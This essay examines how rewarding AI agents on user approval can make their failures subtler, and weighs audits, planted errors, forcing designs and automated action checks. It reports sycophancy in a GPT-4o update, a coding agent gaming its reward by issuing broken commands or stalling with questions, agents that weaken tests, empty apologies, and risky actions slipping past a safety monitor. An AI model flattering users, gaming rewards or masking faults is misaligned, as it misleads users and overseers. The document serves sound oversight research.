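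The clearest case from a deployed system is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

According to OpenAI's fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rewards its models for several things at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment, and the account doesn't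 separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small group of users suggested that people liked the new model. Such trials track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model, so OpenAI was partly judging the update by the same kind of signal it had just trained the model to improve. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

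This case is the best support for the premise because users' reactions shaped both the training and the decision to launch. It is limited, though, because the flattery was conspicuous. The release finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear enough that OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began withdrawing the update on Monday. A smaller change, such as the model mentioning fewer doubts about finished work, might have passed the same tests and stayed.

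### A coding agent that learns from its users

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on how people react when they use it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it before releasing the next version. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often.

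Users would keep more edits and complain less if the code were better, but also if its faults were harder to see. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit. If the agent's code ignores refunds and nobody notices within that hour, the user keeps the edit and doesn't complain, so the faulty edit counts as a success on both measures.

Composer also learned to avoid penalties. Cursor had discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent began issuing broken commands on tasks it would probably fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed both problems by changing what it rewarded. Both cases show how readily training can produce behaviour that avoids penalties, although the agent didn't make bad work look good in either.

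Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with here than in a simulation because real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempt serves as a bug report. This is convincing for tricks that users notice or that change a number Cursor monitors, such as the clarifying questions, which lowered the rate of edits. But faulty work that looks correct would, if anything, improve the numbers.

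Different kinds of evidence support the individual links. Simulations have shown that training on early or uninformed approval can reward misleading answers. OpenAI's experience suggests that this can happen in a real product, and Cursor's shows that users' reactions do train a coding agent. No published study appears to show the whole chain, so it remains an inference that those reactions make a coding agent's subtle failures more common or harder to find.

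### What people like and what they ask for

Companies that choose between versions of an agent based on user satisfaction may reject the more accurate one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions and repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. The model was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, 59.6% with no such instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree with the user and offer validation.

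About 400 people then used these versions, or a milder agreeable one, to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the version with no special instructions. People marked down bluntness, or something like it, but they did not rate the agreeable versions significantly higher than the one with no special instructions. They were not punishing correctness itself, because the policy questions had no right answer and the emails turned out about equally good whichever version people used.

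Naveed and Fain changed only the wording the model received, so their experiment also bears on users' own instructions. A user who is tired of failed tests might write "never give me code that fails its tests". The agent could comply by fixing the code, but it could also weaken the test, or catch the error and carry on with incomplete data. A user who instead writes "stop and tell me if any data is missing" is asking for a conspicuous failure rather than a subtle one, which leaves much less room for cosmetic behaviour.

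Agreeable agents do the most damage when the user is mistaken. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a more sycophantic assistant with a less sycophantic one on problem-solving questions. On questions that contained a misconception, the more sycophantic assistant's answers were more validating in 90% of comparisons but more accurate in only 23%. On open questions, the difference in accuracy was small and not statistically significant. If a user's request assumes that a bill is just the sum of its charges, an agreeable agent is unlikely to ask about refunds.

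Instructions can also help, as a one-sentence request for secure code did in Wu and colleagues' tests. The least certain step in this route is what users do after a conspicuous failure. Developers described deletion lists and specifications to Dhanorkar and colleagues, and these restrict or guide the work rather than just improve its appearance. It is unknown how many users write instructions that address only the symptom.

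### Apologies and explanations

After a user notices a failure, an agent can also influence her reaction by apologising, explaining what went wrong and promising to be more careful, all without getting any better at the task. This is worrying because, in older experiments on automation, explaining why an aid might err raised trust and reliance even when the aid didn't deserve them. The researchers supplied those explanations, so it is an inference that an agent's own apology would have the same effect.

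An apology is informative if it gives the user reason to expect or check something different. Suppose she points out the missing refund. If the agent replies only that it is very sorry, that she is absolutely right and that it will take more care, she still doesn't know where to look next. She would know if it replied that the function ignored refunds, that the annual statements use the same function, and that it hasn't corrected the statements already sent.

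An agent's message is evidence of a fix only if an agent that had fixed nothing would have been less likely to send it. Suppose the user thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has fixed the cause of an error. If agents apologise 95% of the time whether or not they have fixed anything, an apology should leave her estimate at 50%. Now suppose she tries a bill with $120 of charges and a $30 refund, and the total comes to $90. If a properly fixed program would pass this check 90% of the time and an unfixed one 10%, she should raise her estimate to 90%. She should run the bill herself, because an agent can write "$90" in a message without having calculated anything.

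An agent's explanation for a failure needs the same test, which is whether an agent that had fixed nothing could have said it. The Replit agent's remark that it had panicked does not pass this test.

The informative apology may get the worse reaction. It admits to errors the user had not noticed, such as the wrong annual statements, so she could easily lose more trust than she would after a warm apology that admitted nothing new. If she rates the agent immediately, training would favour the warm apology. Liang and colleagues' results make this plausible. Their remedy would also apply here, because by the time the annual statements reached customers, she would know which reply had been more useful.

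### Reasons the drift may be weak

Punishing conspicuous failures is often right, because a crash wastes the user's time and a deleted folder may be impossible to replace. The repairs suggested by the Replit and PocketOS incidents would limit the damage as well as make the agent look safer, which counts against the cynical view that product decisions are only cosmetic.

Many subtle failures become conspicuous later. Scientific American describes a report by DORA, a research group that studies how teams deliver software, that linked greater use of AI to more frequent rollbacks and patches after release. Each rollback is a late chance to find an error and object to it. But the survey can't show how many of those errors were subtle when someone accepted the code, or whether anyone traced them to an agent. A complaint that comes a month later is also of little use in a five-hour training cycle.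 Cursor expects this to improve somewhat as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

The strongest reason to expect only a weak drift is that developers don't depend on users to tell them what is correct. Cursor says developers train coding models mainly in simulated environments, and OpenAI rewards correct answers as well as popular ones. Shapira and colleagues point out that when the reward comes from tests or a proof checker, a reward that favours wrong answers is a fault in the specification, which developers can correct without changing anyone's taste. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for full correctness, evaluators were far less likely to accept the models' wrong work.

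An automatic measure helps only with the errors it covers. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment also used two simple automatic tests, and after training on them the model's wrong programs fooled evaluators more often. If a developer's tests include no refunds, they reward the billing fault just as a hurried user would.

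## Checks that do not depend on an error being noticed

After a conspicuous failure, people tend to look harder at the kind of work that failed. They could instead choose what to check by a rule that doesn't depend on how the work looks. An auditor can pick tasks at random, a manager can plant known errors, a user can work out an answer before seeing the agent's, and software can screen every action. All of these take time or money, and none catches every error.

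### Random audits

In a random audit, someone picks finished tasks at random and checks each one thoroughly, however good it looks. A task that ran smoothly is as likely to be picked as one that crashed twice, so the audit includes work that nobody suspects.

Suppose a share p of tasks contains a subtle error, and an auditor who recognises every error checks n tasks. The chance of finding at least one error is

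1 − (1 − p)^n

because each task is free of errors with probability 1 − p, and the auditor finds nothing only if all n are. If 2% of tasks contain a subtle error, 149 audits give a 95% chance of finding one.

Real auditors miss some errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers fixed about 40% of the silent defects. An auditor who did no better would find an error in only 0.8% of tasks and would need about 373 audits for the same 95% chance of finding at least one. That number depends heavily on the kind of error, because catch rates in the experiment differed between kinds.

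| Chance that the auditor catches the error | Audits needed at a 2% error rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 149 |
| 75% (the ignored refunds) | 199 |
| 40% (the average defect) | 373 |
| 8% (the back-to-back classes) | about 1,900 |

Now suppose the auditor checks 149 tasks and finds no errors. If she never misses an error, the true error rate is probably below 2%, but an agent that gets 1% of tasks wrong would still pass such an audit 22% of the time. If she catches only 40% of errors, the same result is weak evidence against any rate below about 5%. And if she never thinks to try a bill with a refund, she could audit every task the agent has ever done without finding the billing fault.

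The calculation also assumes that the agent stays the same and that its errors are independent. An update to the model makes the old audits less informative, and ten tasks that reuse one faulty function are closer to one test than to ten.

At an hour each, 149 audits take almost four working weeks. Catching an error that occurs once in 1,000 tasks takes about 3,000 audits, even with a perfect auditor. Random audits are therefore better for measuring common subtle errors than for stopping rare catastrophic ones. A company can sample more heavily from expensive work, as long as it still picks at random within each kind of work.

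### Planted errors

A company can estimate how much its auditors miss by planting errors it already knows about. If an auditor catches 8 of 20 planted errors, her catch rate is about 40%. If she also finds 4 real errors, there were probably about 10, so about 6 remain. But with only 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could be anywhere from 20% to 64%, which would mean 6 to 20 real errors. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, the estimate of real errors will be too low.

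Planting errors may also make people better at finding them, since people searching images often miss targets that are rare (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that rarity alone can raise the share of missed targets from 10% to 30% or 40%. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people can still tell them from other items about as well, but are much more willing to answer that no target is there. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average shift.

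People can miss rare items far more often than common ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Researchers disagree somewhat about the cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. If they are right, shorter sessions might help as much as raising people's expectations.

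Airports have tried planting fake threats on a large scale. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of real luggage. Security officers see threats more often and get feedback that they would otherwise almost never get. At many airports, an EU rule requires officers who miss too many planted threats to retrain and pass a test before screening again.

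Officers at one airport caught 88% of the planted threats, but that may overstate how well they would catch real ones. When 51 officers rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to bags. Officers who learn to spot the fakes could score well without getting better at finding weapons. A planted bug written in a different style from the agent's own code would have the same weakness.

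Planted errors also seem to help only with errors like them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T or an O among similar shapes. When every planted target was the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a later experiment, 80% of the planted targets were one letter and 20% the other. Students found the frequently planted letter 79% of the time, up from 71% without planting. They found the other letter 70% of the time, up from 67%, a difference that could have been chance. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had met most often, which may be why they improved mainly on that letter.

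Feedback can help or hurt, depending on which cases it covers. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every search made people even more inclined to answer that no target was present, presumably because it kept confirming that targets were rare. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on planted targets, which taught people to expect targets more often. A reviewer who hears every day that the agent's work was fine is in the same position as the people in Caruso's study, even if every report is true.

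Other remedies have a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also caused more false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduced the effect and that people could prioritise some targets over others, so rewarding reviewers most for catching severe errors might help.

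All of this concerns people looking for a known object in a picture. A code reviewer often doesn't know what she is looking for, which probably makes planting errors less effective.

The largest trial with AI-written code took place in a programming course at the University of Auckland. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,636 sessions from 917 students who asked an AI model to write short programs. Whenever the model's code passed hidden tests, the system tried to replace it with a version containing a small bug, such as a counter that went up by two instead of one. When the first code a student received contained a planted bug, 68% of students responded by editing the code directly, compared with 45% when the model had made its own mistake. Students also fixed the planted bugs more often at the next attempt (90% compared with 51%), though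 the planted bugs were small changes to code that had been correct.

The students knew that the model was likely to make mistakes, and the system showed them which tests had failed, so they were practising repairing conspicuous failures more than noticing subtle ones. No published trial appears to have planted errors in agents' work over weeks of ordinary use and measured whether professional reviewers then caught more real errors. Anyone who tries this will need a reliable list of the planted errors so that none ends up in the finished product.

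### Practice with the right failures

Practice with one kind of error seems to help little with other kinds. The students who had experienced missed alarms, for example, checked diagnoses no more closely than before. A course built around crashes and deleted folders would probably teach people to watch only for failures like those.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can learn a model's weaknesses from descriptions. Twenty participants said whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo for each of 20 questions, studied a description of its strengths and weaknesses, and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them got better at predicting its failures. Nearly all the topics on which accuracy improved were named in the description. Accuracy on general facts, for example, rose from 13% to 87%, but on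 moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied descriptions that didn't fit.

The study had no control group that answered twice without the lesson, and most of the participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends. An earlier experiment with the same material found that teaching did not improve the joint accuracy of people and the model. Both results can be true, because knowing that an agent is bad at refunds does little to help someone who can't work out a refund herself.

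Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for choosing which weaknesses to teach. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fit a pattern, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones. If an agent makes 50 errors, 20 of them in the 60 tasks that involve refunds, the refund pattern has a coverage of 40% and an error ratio of 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. Both measures treat all errors as equally serious, so a company should also weight each error by the harm it does. Otherwise it could spend the whole course on frequent but minor errors, such as spelling mistakes.

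Training for people who use agents should therefore include every kind of subtle error that would do serious damage, in work that passes its tests. Trainees should have to produce an example that exposes each error themselves, and should learn what they missed soon after handing in the work, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did between rounds. The training would need updating as the agent's weaknesses change, which is a real burden when new models appear every few months.

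### Forming a judgement first

An agent's finished answer can shape what a user thinks the right answer is. Researchers call designs that interrupt this "cognitive forcing", for example making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI system's. Before she opens the agent's code, a user might have to write down what a customer with $120 of charges and a $30 refund should pay. She would then have a test case and an expected result.

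*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that forcing people to think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. People liked these designs less, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. The people who most need the help may therefore gain least from it and have the most reason to turn it off.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs did particularly badly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

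*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that ask people to think about an AI's plan, which is closer to how people work with agents. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompt.

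People prompted to look for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people prompted to consider changes, but neither group differed clearly from people given no prompt. An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks linked the assumptions prompt to less accurate feedback than no prompt. Participants found the question about changes more helpful, so a company that chose between the two prompts by asking users would have picked the one with which people accepted faulty work more often.

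Forcing the user to write down her own answer can't supply knowledge she lacks. If she doesn't think of refunds, she will write down $120, and the faulty code will produce the same number. Forcing seems most worthwhile for a few high-stakes decisions on subjects the user knows, since writing down an answer to every task would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

### Automated review

Software can apply the same check to the thousandth action as to the first. In an Anthropic test, 1,053 paid testers refused a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The check stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers stopped 6 that the check would have allowed. About 110 got past both. Unlike the testers, the check did as well late in a session as early on.

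The check did somewhat worse on actions from real work. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 risky actions that Claude had attempted in employees' sessions. With so few examples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. A request to "clean up" some proposed changes, for instance, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

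In a sample of 10,000 actions from ordinary work, only 0.4% were wrongly blocked. Anthropic could have missed fewer dangerous actions by blocking more harmless ones.

| Version of the check | Real risky actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Fast filter, then a closer look at whatever it flags | 17% | 0.4% |

Anthropic chose the second version. Wrongly blocking an action usually causes only one retry, but if the check blocked one harmless action in twelve, many users would probably switch it off.

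Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who approve actions by hand may do different work, and a model graded the harm.

These results show that the check is better than typical clicking, which is a weak standard. Anthropic says that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at one customer, the software company Gusto, who goes back to checking by hand when working on live infrastructure, after weighing the time saved against "how catastrophic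 that would be" if the agent made a mistake. Another customer requires approval before the agent sends messages to other people. Anthropic picked these examples for its own website, so they illustrate sensible practice but don't show how common it is.

None of this addresses wrong results from permitted actions, such as the billing fault. Catching that error requires checking the result, perhaps with a program that compares every invoice with the company's record of refunds. The program would run whether or not anyone had complained, but someone has to think of checking refunds before they can write it.

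### AI reviewers that remember failures

Companies can also have one agent review another's work. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) tested whether AI reviewers react to failures as people do, using a game in which four agents each solve one part of a password. Three ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that set when it would be wrong. An agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's part. The game eliminated any agent that submitted a wrong password, or a random agent if none submitted a password.

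Chen measured an agent's trust by how much less it checked than copies of the same model with no memory of earlier games. With a reliable teammate, the four more capable models cut their checking by 60% to 85%. The effect of a single failure in the first game varied by model.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong once, in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
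| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |

The last two columns exclude games in which the teammate was wrong, so they show how much the agents checked a teammate that was now reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as if it had no good experience of the teammate. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed more of their checks at the teammate that had failed, while the two Claude models spread theirs across the whole team. Checking declined over the next ten good games, but most models still checked more than they did with a teammate that had never failed.

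More checking after a failure isn't necessarily an overreaction. The effect of the failures' timing is better evidence that these models reacted to more than the number of failures. Sonnet directed 57% of its checks at the culprit after two failures in a row, compared with 24% when the two failures were several games apart. Even that difference might be sensible if failures tend to come in runs.

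Too much checking also caused problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, made almost six checks per game even when its teammate was always right, and 99% of its eliminations in the games with failures came from nobody submitting a password. Chen ran only five to ten series of games per condition, the puzzles were simple arithmetic, and newer models have since replaced all the ones tested. The results are still a reason not to let an AI reviewer decide how much to check. The agents learned of a teammate's error only through its consequences, such as a failed password, so a subtle error that never caused trouble would not have made them check more. A company can avoid this by setting a fixed review rate for each kind of work in advance.

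### Dividing a fixed checking budget

A user with limited time should spend each hour where it prevents the largest expected loss. For a given kind of work, the expected undetected cost per task is the rate of errors that get past ordinary review, multiplied by what each one costs. The value of an hour's extra checking is then

saving per hour = expected undetected cost per task × chance that the check finds the error ÷ hours per check

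Suppose, as an invented example, that a user has 12 hours a week for extra checks on four kinds of work.

| Work | Errors left after ordinary review | Cost of each error | Undetected cost per task | Chance a check finds it | Hours per check | Saving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live database changes (4 a week) | 0.5% | $100,000 | $500 | 50% | 2 | $125 |
| Billing code (10 a week) | 2% | $5,000 | $100 | 40% | 1 | $40 |
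| Customer emails (100 a week) | 1% | $200 | $2 | 80% | 0.1 | $16 |
| Button labels (50 a week) | 5% | $10 | $0.50 | 90% | 0.05 | $9 |

She should check all four database changes, which takes 8 hours, and spend the other 4 hours on randomly chosen billing tasks. This saves an expected $1,160 a week. If she instead spent the 12 hours on labels and emails because a misspelled button had just embarrassed her, she would save about $175, even though labels have the highest error rate in the table.

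A conspicuous failure should change this plan only as far as it changes the estimates behind it. If the agent carelessly deleted a folder, she might double her estimate of the error rate in the billing code to 4%. An hour spent checking that code would then save $80. That is a good reason to find more time for billing, but not to take it from the database changes.

The numbers are hard to estimate. Past refunds and repairs give some idea of what errors cost, and planted errors help estimate how many a check would find. To estimate the error rates, she could spend 2 of her 12 hours on random audits across all four kinds of work, which would reduce her expected savings by at most $80 a week. At two hours a week, covering 149 billing tasks would take almost a year and a half, so her estimates would stay rough for a long time. Without the audits, she would have to base them on the errors she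 happened to notice.
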